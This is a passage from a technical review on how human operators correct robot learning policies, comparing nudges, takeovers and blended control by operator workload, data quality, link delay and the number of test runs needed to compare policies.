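The last row gives the average number of rounds a player lost before starting to win consistently. All the results in that row were statistically significant except the one for the quadrotor (p = 0.09).

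Fewer corrections probably also meant less time watching the arm. Its motion lasts 10 seconds, so if each correction took one run at normal speed, a successful round took about 37 seconds with directions and 112 seconds with sized corrections.

But the interface put sized corrections at a disadvantage. The software set the size of a correction by how long the player held a key, reaching the maximum after half a second. A player who wanted a quarter of the maximum had to let go after an eighth of a second. People could probably have controlled the size much better with a joystick or a handle on the arm. The two methods also learned from corrections in different ways, so some of the gap may be due to the learning algorithm. The study is good evidence that directional advice works better than corrections whose size is badly controlled, but it doesn't show that pressing plus or minus is easier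 than nudging a robot.

Jin and colleagues call their method more "effortless" because it needed fewer corrections, but they report no workload ratings. In a survey afterwards, 10 of the 17 players said the robot seemed much smarter with directional corrections. That doesn't measure the players' effort, although a robot that learns quickly is presumably less frustrating to teach. Another novice, who had practised in the game, taught a real quadrotor to fly through a gate with three corrections, but nobody tried the other method on it.

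### Physical nudges and other kinds of feedback

The CR-DAgger and HandITL comparisons of nudges with takeovers scored the trained policies, so they don't show which mode was easier for the operator.

Participants did correct a robot physically in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022). They preferred a learner that combined demonstrations, corrections and preferences over two older learning methods. They also thought it learned better, so it is hard to tell whether effort influenced their preference. When the robot's behaviour after two demonstrations was far from what they wanted, participants chose to keep demonstrating the entire motion, which fits the earlier point that nudges suit small errors.

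Guiding an arm by hand takes noticeable effort. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), participants rated the physical demand of demonstrating this way at 31.7 on average, compared with 3.8 for answering questions about which robot behaviour they preferred. Answering questions also involved less overall workload, and the researchers found no evidence that it took more mental effort. The physical demand of nudging a compliant arm probably falls between the two, since the operator pushes only occasionally but works against a virtual spring each time.

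Mental effort also depends on what the person has to judge. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, grouped the ways of teaching a machine into showing, categorising, sorting and evaluating. In a user study with two kinds of task, evaluating was the most mentally demanding and least usable, while showing and categorising were the least demanding and most usable.

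A takeover is a form of showing, and pressing plus or minus is arguably a form of categorising, so these results give no reason to expect either to be mentally easier. They do suggest that a team should be cautious about asking operators to evaluate the robot's behaviour as well as correct it.

### What shared control saves when the aim is to finish a task

Researchers have often studied shared control as a way to help people finish a task, without retraining the robot afterwards. It can greatly reduce the demands on the operator. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had ten novices use virtual-reality controllers to drill holes in a concrete plate with a robot. In full teleoperation, the operator did everything. In the semi-autonomous mode, the operator chose the target, brought the drill near it and withdrew it afterwards, while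 the robot did the fine alignment and the drilling.

| | Teleoperation | Semi-autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Raw NASA-TLX | 61.7 | 32.9 |
| Mental demand | 67.5 | 40.0 |
| Physical demand | 52.5 | 27.5 |
| Frustration | 60.0 | 30.0 |
| Successful trials | 53% | 82% |
| Time, successful trials | 92.5 s | 38.7 s |

Chen and colleagues report averages without significance tests, but the workload scores differ by 28.8 points with standard deviations of about 7 to 8, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Nearly half of the teleoperated trials failed, which makes it hard to separate the effort of steering from the annoyance of failing. The team also tested the semi-autonomous mode, but not teleoperation, with poor lighting, a partly hidden target and moving obstacles. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much effort the semi-autonomous mode saves when the robot has difficulty, which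 is when an operator would be correcting a policy.

Experienced operators can also benefit from a robot's suggestions. Pérez-D'Arpino, Khurshid and Shah (2020), in *Experimental Assessment of Human-Robot Teaming for Multi-Step Remote Manipulation with Expert Operators*, tested four interfaces for a two-armed robot with 12 experts, including three professional bomb-disposal technicians. In one interface, the robot showed its suggested next motion as an animation and waited for approval. Operators could reject the suggestion and specify their own motion. Working this way took about as long as steering the robot directly with a small mirrored device, but the operators reported significantly lower workload.

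The plan preview in PHIL works in a similar way, but a preview does not always help. When Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues removed only the suggestions from their interface, it became the slowest of the four. Adding a three-dimensional view to direct steering also slowed operators, who had to adjust the view while their hands were busy with the controls, and it did not significantly improve accuracy. A team that adds a preview to a correction system should therefore measure whether it saves more effort than it takes to use.

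Assistance can also increase workload. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), 30 people in three groups of ten steered two robot arms through three tasks. One group had no assistance. For the other two, the robot sometimes took over one arm and moved it to a target. A geometric rule triggered this assistance in one group, and in the other it was triggered by software that estimated from the operator's face, pulse and movements whether they were struggling.

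The unassisted group rated the mental workload of the first task at 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 10, while the assisted groups rated it at 5.9 and 6.2. Ratings for the second task were higher and closer together, at 7.4, 7.9 and 8.0. Liang and colleagues attribute the extra load to learning how the assistance behaves. But each person experienced only one condition, and the team reports no significance tests for these ratings, so the differences could also reflect who was in each group.

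### When operators feel in control

The assisted groups felt more in control, even though they reported more mental work. Participants rated their overall control at 5.8 without assistance, 6.5 with the geometric rule and 7.4 with the software that estimated the operator's state. Their ratings of how well they had mastered the task followed the same order, at 6.1, 7.1 and 8.4. The control ratings may therefore have reflected how well the task went as much as who was moving the arm. The three groups gave nearly the same ratings for how directly the robot responded to their steering.

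Participants briefly worked against the robot when they didn't notice that the assistance had started. A message appeared on the screen, but they overlooked it because they were concentrating on the camera image. In HG-DAgger and BlenDAgger, the operator decides when a correction starts, so surprises are more likely later, for example if the arbitration weight shifts or the policy resumes with an unexpected motion. A signal that the operator can feel in the controls may work better than a message, but conflicts still occurred in Liang and colleagues' system, where the handle moved with the assisted arm.

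Blocking an operator's commands can make a task take longer. Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, had ten people steer a simulated robot with a device that turns sips and puffs of air into commands. Users of such a device easily produce commands they didn't intend. When the software replaced these with its estimate of what the user meant, trials became shorter and workload fell. When the software only blocked them, trials took longer than with no help, because participants had to work out which command it would accept.

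Participants nevertheless felt more efficient with blocking than with no help. A correction system that ignores some of the operator's inputs could also slow operators down without their complaining about it in a questionnaire, but timing the corrections would reveal the slowdown.

The SAPS operator preferred plain teleoperation to a fixed blend, which also suggests a dislike of losing control, but that preference may not hold for BlenDAgger's more responsive blend. BlenDAgger's questionnaire measured whether people were willing to intervene, but none of its four scales measured whether they felt in control.

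### Why helping someone finish is different from helping them teach

In the construction study, the robot took over steps it was good at, such as aligning a drill with a wall, which is easy for a robot with a calibrated camera but hard for a person with a handheld controller. But operators usually correct a robot at steps it is bad at, where its help can hinder them.

The baselines also differ. In the construction study, Chen and colleagues compared assisted control with having the operator steer the robot through the whole task, whereas an operator using takeovers steers only when something goes wrong. Much of the effort that assistance saved in that study is effort a takeover operator never makes, so a nudge or a blend is unlikely to lower a takeover operator's workload by anything close to 28.8 points.

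How well a correction teaches the robot also depends on what gets logged. The software of Gopinath and colleagues makes steering easier by replacing the user's command with its own guess. If a learner treated that guess as the human's correction, it would be learning from the assistance software. If an assistant fixed the robot's mistakes before the operator reacted, the log wouldn't show that the policy needed correcting. Either system could produce poor training data even if operators rated its workload as very low.

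### Measured savings and claimed ones

Smith and colleagues measured shorter successful trials and fewer intervention steps when novices used an adaptive blend than when they used takeovers. Jin and colleagues measured fewer corrections and more successful rounds with directions than with key presses of varying length. Other claims of lower burden go beyond what was measured. Smith and colleagues suggest that seeing the policy's actions during a correction may help operators judge when to start and stop, but the results for the corresponding rating and the timing of interventions were inconclusive. Xu and colleagues argue that a compliant handle makes intervention easy because of how it works. This is plausible and could easily be tested with a questionnaire and a force log.

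Most of these studies also observed each person only briefly, and practice could change the ranking of the modes. The BlenDAgger sessions lasted two hours, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that people might adapt to the system with repeated use. Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues spread their study over two days and found that operators were faster when they repeated a task with the same interface, but not when they repeated it with a different one. Someone with months of takeover experience may therefore need a lot of practice with nudges before the two modes can be compared fairly.

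If the extra workload in Liang and colleagues' assisted groups came from learning how the assistance behaves, it should fade over several sessions. Fatigue would raise workload over a full working day, and a single session can't show which effect is stronger.

The policies in the BlenDAgger user study also stayed fixed while each participant worked. In a real project, the operator's corrections change the policy that they correct next. The almond policies trained on the novices' takeovers never completed the full task, so those novices would probably have had more to correct in the next round. The measured task times don't include that extra work.

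## Choosing a correction mode and testing the choice

A team choosing a correction mode should first find out what its robot gets wrong. Ten or twenty uncorrected runs of the base policy usually show which faults are common. The table gives a starting point for six common faults, and its last column shows whether the advice rests on experiments or only follows from how the modes work.

| Fault | Mode | Log besides the executed action | Learner | Basis |
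|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small offset near contact | Nudge | Policy action, nudge, contact force | Residual policy, with force input if the tool has to press | Experiment |
| Hesitation | Brief nudge or adaptive blend | Predicted chunks, stretches without progress | Fine-tuning on executed actions | Reasoning |
| Wrong object or goal | Early takeover | Instruction, shadow predictions | Preference learning, or fine-tuning with the original demonstrations | Reasoning for the mode, experiment for the learners |
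| Lost grasp | Takeover with relative hand mapping | Hand commands and forces before and after the switch | Fine-tuning | Experiment for the handover, reasoning for the rest |
| State needing retreat | Takeover: recovery, then correction | Where the recovery ends | Fine-tuning | Experiment for pairing the two, reasoning for the mode |
| Danger | Emergency stop, then takeover | Time of the stop, how late it came | One that penalises the actions leading up to the stop | Reasoning for the mode, simulation for the learner |

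The evidence for choosing a correction mode is best for small offsets, because Xu and colleagues compared nudges with takeovers on tasks where such faults were typical. But some offsets are hard for the policy to detect. In Li and colleagues' dexterous-hand work, policies still had difficulty aligning a drill bit to the millimetre, mainly because of blocked views and the limited spatial resolution of vision-only policies. A better-placed camera or a force sensor might fix that, but more nudges probably won't.

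A stuck robot is easy to mistake for one that has finished, since both stand still. *TEAR* (Zhang, Liu and Li, 2026) describes a system that passes control between a remote operator and a policy on the robot. The system detects a stall when successive camera images barely change, and it estimates progress towards the goal. A robot that has stopped moving is probably finished if its estimated progress is high and stuck if it is low. If the policy keeps stopping at the same point, it may be copying pauses in the demonstrations, and deleting those pauses takes less work than correcting each stop.

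When the robot picks the wrong object, the instruction is worth checking first. If the operator asked only for "the mug" and there are two on the table, a takeover can't teach the policy which one the operator meant. When an object slips, the operator usually reacts too late to save the grasp. A takeover can teach the robot to pick the object up again, but to prevent the slip, the operator has to correct the grip earlier in the next run.

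Corrections should come early, whatever the fault, because a late takeover shows the policy how to escape a crash but not how to avoid the situation that led to it. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) trained a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger on three equally large datasets that differed in how late a simulated expert stepped in. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones.

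Zhu and colleagues expect supervisors to wait longer before intervening as they come to trust a policy, so they ask the supervisor to grade each intervention from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (too late). The supervisor can assign the grades after the session. In a simulated motorway task with human supervisors, a learner that used these grades crashed or left the road in 34% of runs, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger.

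### Constraints that narrow the choice

Pushing on a compliant arm only works if the operator can stand safely within reach of it. Remote operators need a hand controller, hand tracking or a leader arm. Without a force sensor, the robot can still learn from nudges where to move, but not how hard to press.

A six-direction hand controller is enough for one arm and a simple gripper. It can't coordinate the fingers of a many-jointed hand, so operators of Li and colleagues' 56-joint robot wear gloves instead. A robot that also has a moving base needs a clear rule about which parts the operator controls during a takeover. The safest default is all of them, as in Ai and colleagues' touch-triggered system.

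Blending is worth trying when operators are inexperienced, because novices' takeovers badly harmed the almond-scooping policies of Smith and colleagues. That evidence comes from one task, so it justifies testing blending with novices more than making it a rule.

Access to the base policy limits the choice of learning method more than the choice of correction mode. If a supplier provides only the policy's outputs, a residual policy can still add to them. Steering the noise doesn't change the weights, but the software must be able to run the network's internal steps. A team that has the weights but not the original demonstrations should avoid fine-tuning on corrections alone. It also can't use PHIL's preference learning, which needs those demonstrations.

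For residual policies, Xu and colleagues advise starting with a base policy that succeeds at least 10–20% of the time. They base this on their experience with two tasks and leave a theoretical threshold to future work. Below that range, fine-tuning on takeovers or blends is probably the better choice, because both have improved policies that almost never completed their task.

### Correcting over a delayed link

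A remote operator sees the robot's movements late, and the correction also takes time to reach the robot. For example, if the round trip takes 250 milliseconds and the gripper may travel at most 3 mm before a correction arrives, it can move no faster than 12 mm per second, even if the operator reacts instantly.

Delay also makes nudges overshoot. If the operator adds 1 mm per step at 20 steps per second and lets go when the screen shows the gripper on target, the robot will receive five extra nudges and move the gripper 5 mm too far. Human reaction time adds to the overshoot. In a takeover, the operator can make a small movement, wait for the picture to update and then make another, because the policy isn't moving the arm in the meantime. Takeovers are therefore safer on a slow link, unless the software slows or pauses the policy during a nudge.

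That advice rests on reasoning, but experiments with ordinary teleoperation support the part about waiting. *HuMiT* (2026) reports that operators of slower humanoid systems had to pause and correct after each motion, which substantially slowed data collection. In *ExtremControl* (2026), added delay cut successful table-tennis returns from 80% to 20%, while the time to stack cubes rose only from 7.6 to 10.1 seconds. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) found that people driving a mobile robot slowed down to compensate for delay, but their accuracy still fell.

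Delay on the policy's side also matters, for example when the policy runs on a distant server. *ForceDelta-VLA* (2026) added 200 milliseconds of delay to the base policy's actions on two plug-insertion tasks. Success fell by 15 percentage points with one method and 25 with another, although these figures come from only 20 trials of each method at each delay.

The software also needs a rule for when commands stop arriving. In the real-robot version of Zhang and colleagues' system, a command expires after half a second, and the arm then holds its last target position. This rule is sensible for a takeover but can be dangerous for a nudge. Repeating a nudge of 3 mm per step for half a second would move the gripper another 30 mm, so a nudge should drop to zero when the link fails.

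If the link is often bad, the policy can take over from the operator. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a real arm, with ten runs per method. The policy alone succeeded in 50% of runs and constant teleoperation in 100%. Automatic switching succeeded in 90%, with the operator in control for 27.4% of steps. Successful runs took 63.7 seconds on average with switching and 28.3 seconds with teleoperation.

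The switching software had better signals about the network than about the task. Delay and packet loss rose clearly before experts handed control to the policy, but none of the visual signals changed significantly before they took control back. In a separate simulated test, the software predicted only two of seven expert handovers. For now, it seems wise to let software detect a failing network link and let the operator judge when the policy needs correcting.

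### Nudge by default, take over for recovery

Most robots have more than one kind of fault, so a combined setup is often the best choice. The operator nudges the robot to correct small errors and takes over when a nudge isn't enough. Li and colleagues built both modes into one interface but tested them as separate data sources, so the benefit of combining them in one session is still an assumption.

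A simple rule for escalating is to take over if the nudge has been at its limit for half a second and the error isn't shrinking. The operator should switch deliberately, such as by pressing a pedal. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) ranks interventions by mental effort, with switching a system off among the easiest. The emergency stop should be similarly easy to use, working in every mode without the operator having to remember which one is active.

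A leader arm that follows the policy's commands, as in *AutoIntervene* (2026), suits this arrangement because one device can serve for both modes.

*HELP* (2026), a system for supervising robots at scale, keeps transitions between modes identifiable by labelling policy control, standby, human control and reset as separate states. At a takeover, it deletes the policy's remaining commands and stays in standby until the operator's virtual-reality signal is synchronised. During a reset, it locks the robot so that someone can safely rearrange the scene. Logging these states makes it possible to exclude the seconds between modes from the human's data.

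For example, suppose a peg jams, the operator first tries a nudge and then takes over:

| Time | What happens | Label | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 s | The policy works alone | Uncorrected, with the last 2 s marked separately | None by default |
| 4–6 s | The operator nudges at the limit, without success | Escalated nudge | Direction only |
| 6–6.5 s | The software waits for the operator's signal | Standby | None |
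| 6.5–9 s | The operator backs the peg out | Recovery | Fine-tuning |
| 9–12 s | The operator lines the peg up and inserts it | Correction | Fine-tuning |
| 12–13 s | The policy resumes | Return | None as human data |

Under *RaC*'s rules, the episode would end at 12 seconds. The escalated nudge needs its own label because the executed actions from those two seconds include the policy's pushing, which the operator failed to overcome. Whether to use the uncorrected stretch is a judgement call. Smith and colleagues used such stretches in simulation but left them out on the real robot after finding that they made the policy worse.

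The order of training matters if takeovers update the whole policy and nudges train a residual policy. The team should first fine-tune the whole policy on the takeovers, then recompute the nudges for the new policy.

### A pilot with equal operator time

A pilot should give each mode the same number of operator minutes. *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* instead compared three interfaces using the same number of robot runs for each, and reported collection time separately. That works for comparing the data, but it leaves out the extra runs a faster mode could have supplied in the same time.

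Suppose four operators practice first, then each spend 30 minutes on takeovers and 30 minutes on nudges, in a balanced order. Those 30 minutes include watching, aligning devices and resetting the scene. If a takeover mode needs two people, the time of both counts. A run takes 100 seconds on average with takeovers and 80 seconds with nudges. The base policy stays the same throughout, and the team trains one new policy on each dataset with the same learner and settings. The team then tests the policies without an operator, from starting positions not used during collection.

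| | Takeovers | Nudges |
|---|---|---|
| Operator time | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Runs collected | 72 | 90 |
| Success before | 40% | 40% |
| Success after | 50% | 70% |
| Gain per operator hour | 5 points | 15 points |

In this invented example, nudging gains three times as much per hour. Residual policies may favour nudges, so it would be worth training a second kind of learner on both datasets, which takes no extra operator time. Another two hours spent on fresh demonstrations would show whether correcting the robot is worthwhile at all.

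The order of testing can also distort the result, for example if the lighting changes or a gripper pad wears down. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) recommends switching between policies at random within one session, without telling the evaluator which one is running. Arkhangelskiy considers this the most valuable part of his testing protocol.

### How many test runs the pilot needs

The usual 20 test runs per policy are far too few to distinguish 50% from 70%. With 10 successes against 14, Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.33. A standard approximation for the number of runs needed per policy is

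$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true success rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the test's power). For 50% and 70%, the calculation is

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.25 + 0.21)}{0.04} \approx 90$$

A slightly stricter version of the formula gives 93. To distinguish 60% from 70%, it gives 356 trials per policy, the same number *Physical AI* (2026) reports. With 20 runs per policy, a team can reliably detect only gaps of about 40 points or more, such as 50% against 90%.

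At 45 seconds per run, testing the base policy and both new policies 90 times each takes about 3.4 hours, nearly as long as collecting the corrections. Few teams do this much testing. Arkhangelskiy reviewed 13 recent papers that followed standard practice and found that they typically used 10 to 20 runs per condition and never reported confidence intervals. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives an example in which one policy succeeds in 15 of 18 runs and another in 11 of 17, which still leaves an 11% chance that the second policy is better.

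Testing both policies from the same starting positions can reduce the number of runs needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives 57 matched pairs as the number needed to detect a 20-point difference in success rate. By the usual formula for paired tests, that holds if the policies' outcomes differ at about 30% of the starting positions. If success at a given position depended purely on luck, policies with success rates of 50% and 70% would differ at half of the positions, and the test would require about 96 pairs. Pairing therefore helps only when some starting positions are consistently harder than others.

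Sequential tests can also help by letting a team stop once the evidence is clear. *Physical AI* describes one that needs up to 32% fewer trials. But very close comparisons can still take many trials. For one pair of carrot-placing results, *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) estimates that even an idealised sequential test would need 500 trials to have an 80% chance of finding the difference.

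Measuring more than success or failure gets more information from each run. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) compares policies by how far they progress through a task, and Arkhangelskiy compares how long they take to succeed. With 25 runs per object, his test detected a difference between two policies that comparing success rates did not reveal. But with four objects, that was still 100 runs per policy.

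### Warning signs during collection

If the operator's nudges get larger each round, for example from 4 to 6 to 9 mm, the updated policy may be getting worse. The operator can check by correcting the original base policy again. If the nudges return to their old size, the team should go back to that policy and train it once on all the corrections the operator has made to it. If they stay large, the task or the operator's habits have probably changed.

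When an operator is working against the policy, the log shows the human command and the policy action pointing in opposite directions for seconds at a time. If the conflict ends when the policy predicts its next chunk, having it predict more often should help. If the conflict continues, the new predictions also differ from what the operator intends, and the operator should take over. These stretches shouldn't go into the training data as good actions. When the policy commands +3 mm and the operator −3 mm, the executed action is zero, so the policy would learn to stand still.

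When the corrected runs go well but the retrained policy does poorly by itself, replaying the recorded commands several times from the same starting position, with no operator, can help find the cause. If the replays fail too, the log may be missing part of what the operator did. Xu and colleagues warn that a position recorded while a person is pushing on the robot can lead to a different result once that person lets go. Recording contact forces helps here. If the replays succeed, the problem is more likely to be in the learner or its inputs. The operator can then check whether the policy's camera images contain enough information by correcting the robot using only those images.

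One operator may also supply most of the corrections. That person may simply have worked more shifts, so the first thing to compare is corrections per hour of supervision. If the rates still differ, the operators probably disagree about when to step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices supervising a mobile robot stepped in early, while experts waited until it met an obstacle and then guided it more consistently. Showing all operators the same recorded runs and asking when they would intervene can help them agree on a rule. The team can also give each operator's data equal weight in training. Anything that learns from the timing of corrections, such as the gate of Singh and colleagues, needs to be tested on an operator whose data was left out of its training.
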